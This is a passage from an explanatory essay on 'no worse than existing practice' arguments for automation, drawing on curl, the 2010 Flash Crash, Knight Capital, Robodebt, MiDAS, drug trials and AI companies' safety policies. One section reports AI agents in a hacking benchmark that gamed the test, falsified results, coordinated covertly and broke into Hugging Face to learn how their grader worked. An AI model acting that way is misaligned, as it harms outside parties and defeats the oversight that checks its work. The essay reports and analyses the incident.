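This backlog is like the one in the example of the clerks and the appeals office, except that here the machine's output is mostly correct. If a scanner finds 100 real flaws a month in a program whose developers can repair 30, the backlog grows by 70 a month, and a more accurate scanner would not change that. An attacker with the same tools could find any of the unrepaired flaws. Even after developers repair a flaw, users remain exposed until they install the new version.

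### Caps, deposits and other remedies

Most remedies that archives and software projects have tried are too recent, or coincided with too many other changes, for anyone to measure their effect properly.

| Remedy | Result so far |
|---|---|
| curl asked reporters to declare AI use | People soon stopped admitting it |
| curl banned some reporters | They could return under new accounts |
| curl stopped paying for reports | Junk faded, but the total number of reports rose |
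| arXiv limited people to two papers a month | Record submissions in the first month |
| SocArXiv, an archive for social science, paused new papers about AI | The pause lasted about three months, and a new AI policy followed |

The SocArXiv pause, which Price (2026) reports in *Repositories*, was a crude filter because it turned away even good papers for their subject. arXiv had chosen a narrower filter in autumn 2025, when it began to require outside peer review for computer science review articles and position papers but not for ordinary research papers, as The Decoder reported. This moves the screening to journals and conferences, whose reviewers may be just as busy.

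Punishing careless authors is harder. In May 2026, arXiv announced a ban on authors who submit AI content without checking it. A critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that staff could enforce such rules at scale. Moderators are already short of time, and they have to find the offending passages before they can ban anyone.

A refundable deposit would again discourage careless reports. In the bounty example, suppose each reporter pays $20 and gets it back if the report describes a real problem. Someone with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 would expect to gain $10 and lose $19.80, so sending in hunches would lose money on average. But a tool as accurate as Anthropic's scanner would lose only about $1.80 per report in deposits. Deposits would therefore reduce the junk reports of 2025 much more than the good reports of 2026.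 A nonrefundable fee would discourage good reports too, and curl would be charging volunteers for helping it.

AI could also do more of the checking, but a model that screens reports may share the mistakes of the model that wrote them. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they had one model grade another. Repairs are still only partly automated. Many of the scanner's findings came with a suggested patch, and a few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Developers may get more use from the same tools by running them before releasing a new version, so that fewer flaws reach users.

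curl has also changed how it handles reports. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. More than 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity, so this opens most of the work to outside helpers. The price is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the repair. Stenberg accepted this because the flaws were minor and the team could see no other way to cope. The project couldn't simply ignore small vulnerabilities, because under the international system for numbering them, someone else can register a flaw that its developers refuse to register.

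It is too early to say whether outsiders will do enough of the work. In May, Stenberg asked companies that build curl into their products to pay for more developers. This would let the project make more corrections instead of restricting what people send it, but he did not expect much to come of the request.

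## Case reports of automated systems that failed

A report on a single failure shows that something can go wrong and how it did, but not how often, because nobody investigates the days when a system worked. The trading software that cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 normally handled about 1% of all trading in American shares, but no official report covers those ordinary days. Investigators also pick cases where the damage was large, so the faults they describe are much worse than average.

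Still, one case is enough to refute the claim that a system cannot make things worse. Official inquiries can also demand documents and question witnesses, so they often show which assumption failed. Most of the systems in these cases used simple rules rather than AI, but people could have made the same "no worse" argument for them.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A program began selling them at 2:32 p.m. in New York. Its target was 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues).

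Trading volume is a poor measure of how much people want to buy, so a limit of 9% of volume is less cautious than it sounds. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 900. If volume then doubles because nervous traders are passing the same contracts back and forth faster, the target rises to 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The short-term traders who normally buy from hurried sellers and soon resell never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

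Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary customers. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the trades that were more than 60% off, but someone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

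The assumption that there would be time to correct a mistake proved false. The same company had sold 75,000 contracts before, through a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. According to the official report, that sale took more than five hours, while the one on May 6 took about 20 minutes. Someone selling by hand would have had many chances to notice the falling price and stop.

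Testing each program separately might not have revealed the danger. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. The market, however, could no longer absorb the selling.

Another trader's software also put pressure on the market that day, alongside the fund's program. The trader used it for more than four hours to place large orders and change them more than 81,000 times so that hardly any went through, according to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2016). Misleading other traders about supply and demand is an old practice, but nobody could do it at that rate by hand.

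### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012, began with one technician's oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and the technician missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and certain customer orders now switched it on by accident. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether the function still worked, so the function now kept trading after an order was complete.

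In about 45 minutes, the 212 customer orders that reached the faulty function led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each of those minutes. If losses built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. A clerk who mistakenly entered the same order every five seconds for 45 minutes would have placed 540 orders.

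Human monitoring didn't help at Knight. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw huge positions build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the orders.

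Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. A manager who relied on human supervision as the safeguard would have needed staff to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while it was costing $10 million a minute.

The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. The rule had existed for more than a year before the episode.

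### What circuit breakers changed

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The market's fall of about 9% in May 2010 was too small to trigger them. Regulators then added automatic pauses for individual shares and later replaced these with price bands, which prevent trades at prices too far from a share's recent price.

These rules give people time to think, and they apply to every trader, so no firm has to stop while its rivals keep trading. But price moves trigger them, and a firm can ruin itself without moving prices very far. Of the 154 stocks in Knight's case, the SEC counted 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made over half the trades. A limit on Knight's own orders would have taken effect much sooner.

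Trading pauses can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, the new rules triggered more than 1,200 halts, and traders had difficulty pricing funds that held halted shares.

A circuit breaker also needs a number that shows within seconds when something is wrong. Exchanges can use prices, but a benefits agency may have only letters from people who say they owe nothing, and it can take years for anyone to act on those letters.

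### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to recover overpaid benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme calculated a debt by first dividing a person's annual income, taken from tax records, equally among the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they had not underreported their income. Anyone who failed to do so got a demand for repayment.

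Suppose two people each earn $26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half. One receives benefits only after losing the job and honestly reports no income. The other receives benefits while working and hides the job. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These benefit rules are simplified.)

| | Honest person | Person who hid the job |
|---|---|---|
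| Real income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $2,000 |
| Income according to averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit really due per fortnight | $500 | $0 |
| Real debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $6,500 |
| Debt according to averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |

Both people get the same demand for payment, although one owes nothing. The tax figure and the arithmetic are correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight. An expert witness for the Royal Commission explained in Austaxpolicy that this assumption is particularly bad for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

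Before Robodebt, a difference between tax records and reported income was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers contacted the person, examined the file and could require employers to provide information, according to an extract from the Royal Commission's report posted on Self Employed Australia's website. Robodebt removed these checks, so an unconfirmed figure was enough to raise a debt, and anyone who couldn't disprove the figure might also get an automatic 10% penalty.

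The officers had checked about 20,000 files a year, according to the commission's overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Even if every check had produced a false debt, they would have needed 20 years to reach 400,000 people. The assumption that the system would make about as many errors as the officers therefore failed. Its errors were also far from independent, because the same formula misjudged people with irregular work in the same way.

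The process for correcting errors also failed. Some letters had no phone number and didn't explain the debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. So many people asked for help that the department hired temporary staff who didn't know enough to help them. Some people had trouble getting a review because the agency wanted old payslips or bank statements. Previously, an officer could have asked the employer for these records.

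### Why nobody stopped it

The scheme could have ended much earlier. The Department of Social Services received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Officials paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but in April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it was lawful. The scheme resumed and continued until the government's senior lawyer advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

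The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people. Robodebt was thus as much a failure of people as of automation.

But automation made their dishonesty much more harmful. Under the old system, an official who hid legal advice would still have needed many compliance officers to raise the debts one by one, and some of them would have noticed that the figures were wrong. Reversing the scheme also depended on other institutions. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian bank regulator APRA, reports that commissioner Catherine Holmes found that four of them, including the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, had presented no real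 obstacle to the scheme.

Individual appeals are a weak check on an error that affects many people if each successful appeal helps only one person. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore recommended publishing important tribunal decisions on social security, including those at the first stage of appeal. It also recommended letting independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions and generally pausing debt collection while a person disputes the debt. With these changes, an agency could learn from one successful appeal about an error in thousands of similar cases.

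### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit claims with employers' records. In some cases it spread a person's pay evenly over three months. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden income.

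MiDAS was more serious than Robodebt because it accused people of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a payroll record can't show whether an overpayment came from deceit or an innocent mistake. The system sent people questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used, and treated failure to answer as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a person accused of taking $1,000 might have to pay $5,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

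Staff had previously investigated suspected fraud themselves. The state later reviewed the findings from 2013 to 2015, with these results.

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | About 40,200 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The error rate was roughly half as high when people were involved, but nearly half of their findings were still wrong. The bottom row does not measure how well staff did before 2013, because they were now starting from cases the system had flagged. The two groups of cases may also have differed. Still, the review suggests that adding a person at the end of a bad process does not match the results of the old process.

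Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide alone in 2015, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt would have passed a serious test of whether it did no worse than people. Either agency would have found the problem if it had asked experienced staff to recheck a few hundred random cases before launch. The two cases are strong evidence that governments may deploy a system without such a test, but they give little reason to doubt systems that have passed one.

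### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR.

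| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 | One agent starts the main message board, and more than 50 others join within a few hours |
| July 10 | Agents start trying to get into Hugging Face |
| July 11 | They gain control of some of its servers, and hundreds more agents join the attack |
| July 12 | Many agents' runs end at the same time, for unknown reasons, and activity drops |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |

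In those few days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to pass a test. Some of the test's exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and many of the agents given one looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the exercises, but they expected an automated grader to read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

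OpenAI had not included that check, so their first method of cheating would have succeeded. They broke into another company because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

OpenAI initially reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that this was a less important motive, since many of the agents already believed that their exercises had no solutions. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

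The assumption that any harm would be of a familiar kind proved wrong. Testing an agent alone can show how often it cheats, but not what it will do when other agents offer it help and ask for help in return. On the message board, some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours quickly joined it. Agents recognized that this was unethical and outside their task, but they generally wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful.

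The agents' errors were also not independent. An internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the attack, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When most agents are copies of one model, an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade many others.

The overall rate of misbehavior might have looked fairly low. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But the harm depended on what those agents did together, and 700 were easily enough to cause it.

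Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read the raw reasoning of many agents, which outsiders can rarely do. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators analyzed about 1,300 very long transcripts using AI tools that were often unreliable. At least 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves to see whether it would do the same again.

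The investigation also does not show how common such behavior is. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehavior at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Nobody can calculate a rate from those incidents without knowing how many runs ended normally. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically, which would be a first step toward estimating one.

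### People do these things too

One reply to these cases is that people also crash markets, demand money nobody owes and break into companies. That is true, and each case involved a good deal of ordinary human behavior.

| Case | What people had done before | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Panic selling and deceptive orders | A collapse and recovery within 36 minutes |
| Knight Capital | Duplicate orders and careless installations | Millions of trades from 212 orders |
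| Robodebt | Averaging, false debts and hidden legal advice | Debts for hundreds of thousands of people without the old checks |
| MiDAS | False accusations of fraud | Tens of thousands of fraud findings with no human decision |
| Hugging Face | Hacking, cheating and conspiracies | Hundreds of AI agents joining an attack within hours |

The reply works best for the 2010 crash. On October 19, 1987, when people still did much of the trading by hand, American shares fell by more than 20% and took about two years to recover. Trading programs contributed to that crash too, so it isn't a purely human baseline. But anyone who wanted to return to slower markets would have to explain why the 1987 losses were preferable to the 2010 fall, which mostly reversed the same afternoon.

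The reply is much weaker for Robodebt. Officials had used averaging before, according to the Royal Commission. But they had used it alongside other evidence, and they could handle only a limited number of files. The scheme removed both the other evidence and the limit on volume. Both had protected people, though nobody had designed the limit as a safeguard.

The reply that criminals break into companies every day uses the wrong baseline for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not replacing criminals, so they should be compared with human security experts whom OpenAI might have hired to do the same exercises. Some of those experts might have cheated on an impossible exercise, but it is hard to imagine 700 of them attacking another company over a weekend to find out how the test was graded.

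## Rules that accept a system because it adds no risk

Railway and medicine regulators have for decades required a comparison with existing practice, a test that Robodebt and MiDAS never faced. More recently, AI companies have put the no-worse argument into their safety policies. Several of them use a competitor's less safe product as the baseline, which would look strange in most other industries.

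### Trains that are at least as safe as the old ones

French railway regulators use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) quote a definition under which a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art".

"Globally" refers to the total risk. Suppose an old metro line has eight deaths per billion trips from collisions and two from accidents at the doors. A driverless line with three deaths from collisions and five at the doors would pass, because the total falls from ten to eight, even though the doors are more than twice as dangerous. A system can therefore pass GAMAB with a new source of harm if something else improves enough, though passengers who are more at risk at the doors, such as those in wheelchairs, might object.

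GAMAB should make railways safer over time, because once the new line is the state of the art, the next one has to match eight deaths instead of ten. But the comparison doesn't show whether eight deaths are acceptable. A German railway principle, minimum endogenous mortality, addresses this with a fixed limit that doesn't depend on how dangerous existing railways are. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and lets one technical system add no more than about 1 in 100,000.

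A regulator can also choose a better baseline than average practice, as Britain has done with its "careful and competent" driver.

### Medicines that may be slightly worse

Researchers often test a new medicine against an existing one because it would be unethical to give sick people a placebo. The new medicine may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, so doctors might accept it even if it cures slightly fewer people. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers decide in advance how much worse it may be, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

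Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients, the new drug cures 79.5% in a trial, and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points worse to 0.7 points better, the new drug passes. In a smaller trial with the same cure rates, the interval might run from 4 points worse to 3 points better, and the drug would fail. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference, so a weaker rule that required only that would have passed the drug both times. A company that tests an AI system on a few dozen cases and finds "no significant difference" from its staff has therefore shown very little.

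The margin becomes a problem when each new drug is the baseline for the next. If each drug may be 2 percentage points worse than the last, five approvals could lower the cure rate from 80% to 70%. If 70% of patients would recover without treatment, the fifth drug would then have no benefit, even though it passed the same test as the others. Statisticians call this drift "biocreep".

A full 10-point loss is unlikely, because a drug that is really 2 points worse passes only 2.5% of the time. But in a trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time, a drug that is 1 point worse would pass about 37% of the time. Companies can also keep testing candidates until one passes. The simplest remedy is to compare every new drug with the original, which limits the permitted loss to 2 points however many drugs follow.

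Narrow margins require large samples. The trial in this example would need about 8,400 patients in each group, but only about 340 with a margin of 10 points. This also applies to AI. To show with the same confidence that an error rate of 3% has not risen by more than half a point, an agency would need about 24,000 decisions by its staff and another 24,000 by the machine.

Careless testing also favors the new product. If half the patients in a trial forget their pills, two very different drugs will look alike. Similarly, a test that doesn't bring out an AI model's full abilities can make it look no more dangerous than its predecessor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

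### Comparisons in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases for AI are comparative, like the one for the tool that scored contract bids slightly more consistently than two humans. In these cases, developers argue that an existing system is acceptable and that the new one is similar enough, or better, so they don't need to estimate the absolute risk of a catastrophe. That risk is difficult to estimate because catastrophes are rare.

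Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lets a company skip some requirements, including evaluation by outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different ways for it to cause serious harm, it scores no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities (apart from negligible differences), and the company knows of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would increase the risk.

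The rule partly protects against drift. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, so a model accepted through the shortcut should not become the next reference. The company must also know the reference model well, which in practice favors its own models over a rival's. The exception for older models protects less, because some of them reached the market before such assessments were required. Test scores also can't show whether ten times as many people will use the new model.

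Comparing AI systems with people is harder. External reviewers of one of Google DeepMind's safety cases found the analogy between AI systems and employees weak. Companies survive some dishonest employees, but an employee works at human speed, can go to prison, and usually has to persuade others to get the whole office involved in a plan. A thousand copies of one model may share a fault from the start. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents joined an attack within hours.

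### A rival's model as the baseline

The argument that a system adds no risk is strongest when a competitor has already released something equally dangerous. If a terrorist can download a capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards on another company's model may do little except make it refuse biology students' questions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause for this situation. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and three conditions apply:

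- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

These are real constraints, particularly the public admission, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group should also consider the risk from other companies' models when judging whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing a change.

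Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, found ideas like OpenAI's in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025.

| Company | How other models could affect its decisions, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower safeguards under the conditions above |
| Anthropic | It might lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
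| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

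Meta's test can clear every company that contributes to a risk. If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, removing either model would still leave the attack possible. Neither model is then critical under the test, although together they have made the attack possible.

The written rules may soon change. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its framework. Axios called this a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the marginal-risk clause. On September 1, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra as "Critical" in *Path to Astra*, and it does not appear to have published a replacement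 by early December.

OpenAI was stricter that summer than the marginal argument required. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures did not depend on what competitors did, but they followed an accident that had embarrassed the company.

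### How Anthropic's exception became its policy

Anthropic's policy shows how a narrow exception can grow. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Under version 2, in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. The company reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and promised to urge the US government to regulate.

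Version 3, in February 2026, went further. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. Where it had planned strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did less, it now commits itself to weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguards already in place, but protection against theft by the most capable governments, for example, changed from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry.

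The current version is 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and is the latest listed on Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer everyone to be careful but loses by being careful alone. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

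The reasoning is plausible, but every developer can use it. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can avoid the risks the other poses, but together they could avoid many of them.

Anthropic has tried to make this argument hard to use. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share, it has to publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve. The chapter on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) relies mainly on a different claim, that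 the absolute risk is low.

The commitments about competitors are easier to escape. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It also promises to match its rivals' precautions if it has strong evidence that they are all very careful. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions hold, so when in doubt it may go ahead. OpenAI's clause is better in this respect because OpenAI has to confirm the facts about a rival before it can lower its safeguards, so it must keep them when in doubt.

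Whether the commitments apply also depends on the definition of a "highly capable" model, which is one that passes a threshold for automating AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said on November 9 that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress and future models. This leaves some doubt about whether the commitments apply to any existing model.

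Williams and Freund were critical of version 3 at first but later viewed it more favorably. They think a company should be honest about a promise it would probably break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

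Anthropic can still choose to be more careful than its policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This shows that a company can slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals, though six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy implied.

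### When a rival's carelessness makes no difference

A company might want to lower its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues argue that doing so leaves total risk unchanged only under conditions that often don't hold.

The company has to judge the rival's model correctly, which is difficult because a competitor may exaggerate its model's abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Mistakes about rivals are also likely to favor the company making the judgment, because weaker safeguards save it money.

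The harm must also not grow with the number of users. This condition fails for many ordinary accidents, such as injuries from bad medical advice. Suppose a careless company has 100 million users and causes one serious injury a year per million users, while a careful competitor has 300 million users and causes a tenth as many per million.

| | Careless company | Larger competitor | Total injuries a year |
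|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor keeps its safeguards | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Competitor lowers them to match | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Each product is now "no worse" than something already on the market, but the number of injuries has tripled.

The argument works better for deliberate misuse, since a person who wants to build a weapon needs only one good source of help. But it holds only if that person knows the less safe model exists and can easily switch to it. If 100 would-be attackers use a famous chatbot and only 30 have heard of a less safe alternative, lowering the chatbot's safeguards helps the other 70. Running a downloadable model may also take more skill and computing power than typing a question into a website.

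Finally, the risks must not compound. An attacker may get more help from two models together than from either alone if one is better at planning and the other at writing code. A second dangerous model also creates a second chance of an accident. If each independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might help each other, and so do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone.

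The marginal argument is therefore reasonable for a narrow class of cases, such as a small downloadable model that can do only what a popular free one already can. It is much weaker for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It is also weaker for AI systems that act on their own, because another system's misbehavior doesn't prevent theirs.

Even accurate judgments that a system adds no risk can lead to a bad result when every company makes them. One careless company could cause several others to lower their safeguards at once, and their releases would then become the baseline for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. GAMAB has the opposite effect because it requires new systems to match the state of the art rather than the worst railway.

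### Before AI or after it

Companies can choose a baseline without modern AI or one that includes the models already available, and OpenAI's framework uses both. OpenAI rates a model's biological capabilities as "High" if the model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework's clause on rivals uses the models available at the time as the baseline. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons is what a team could do without the model, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

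A fixed date prevents the drift that occurs in drug trials. With AI, the drift can be faster because the margin may be a percentage of a growing risk, as when a regulator accepts any model that raises the risk by no more than 20% over the best existing model.

| Successive releases | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 44% |
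| 5 | 20% | 149% |
| 10 | 20% | 519% |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. A limit on each step is also easy to avoid. A company that isn't allowed to release a model 50% more dangerous than its last one can reach that level in three smaller steps, and several companies taking turns can reach it quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that with shifting baselines, total risk could increase without anyone noticing.

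The size of the original risk matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also warns that if the baseline includes the models competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

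But a baseline from before AI can also mislead. If a freely downloadable model already gives full instructions for an attack, a new model with the same abilities looks very dangerous compared with the tools of 2021. Withholding it would hardly make anyone safer, and users would lose its benefits. OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models for this reason. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* defends such comparisons, but cautions that one made at release can't establish how much harm the model will cause later. It recommends testing again after significant changes, such as new tools.

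The older baseline is also becoming harder to measure. Researchers can ask volunteers to plan a laboratory task without AI, but in a few years many volunteers may never have worked without it. Some dangers have no such baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risks such as cyberattacks first without language models and then with them, but notes that this works differently for loss of control over AI, because that risk did not exist before.

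Anthropic ran into a related difficulty with its threshold for automated research. It will consider the threshold met if, among other things, AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 requires the pace to be double both what Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without much help from AI. Suppose human researchers alone would now progress at only half their former pace, because the easy ideas have run out, and AI brings them back to their former pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic chose this deliberately because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a reader who looked only at the steady pace could underestimate how much the company depended on AI.

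A regulator needs both baselines. The older one shows how much danger AI has added in total, and so how much a country should spend on defenses such as vaccines. The newer one shows whether restricting a particular model would reduce that danger.

### Whether "not worse" is enough

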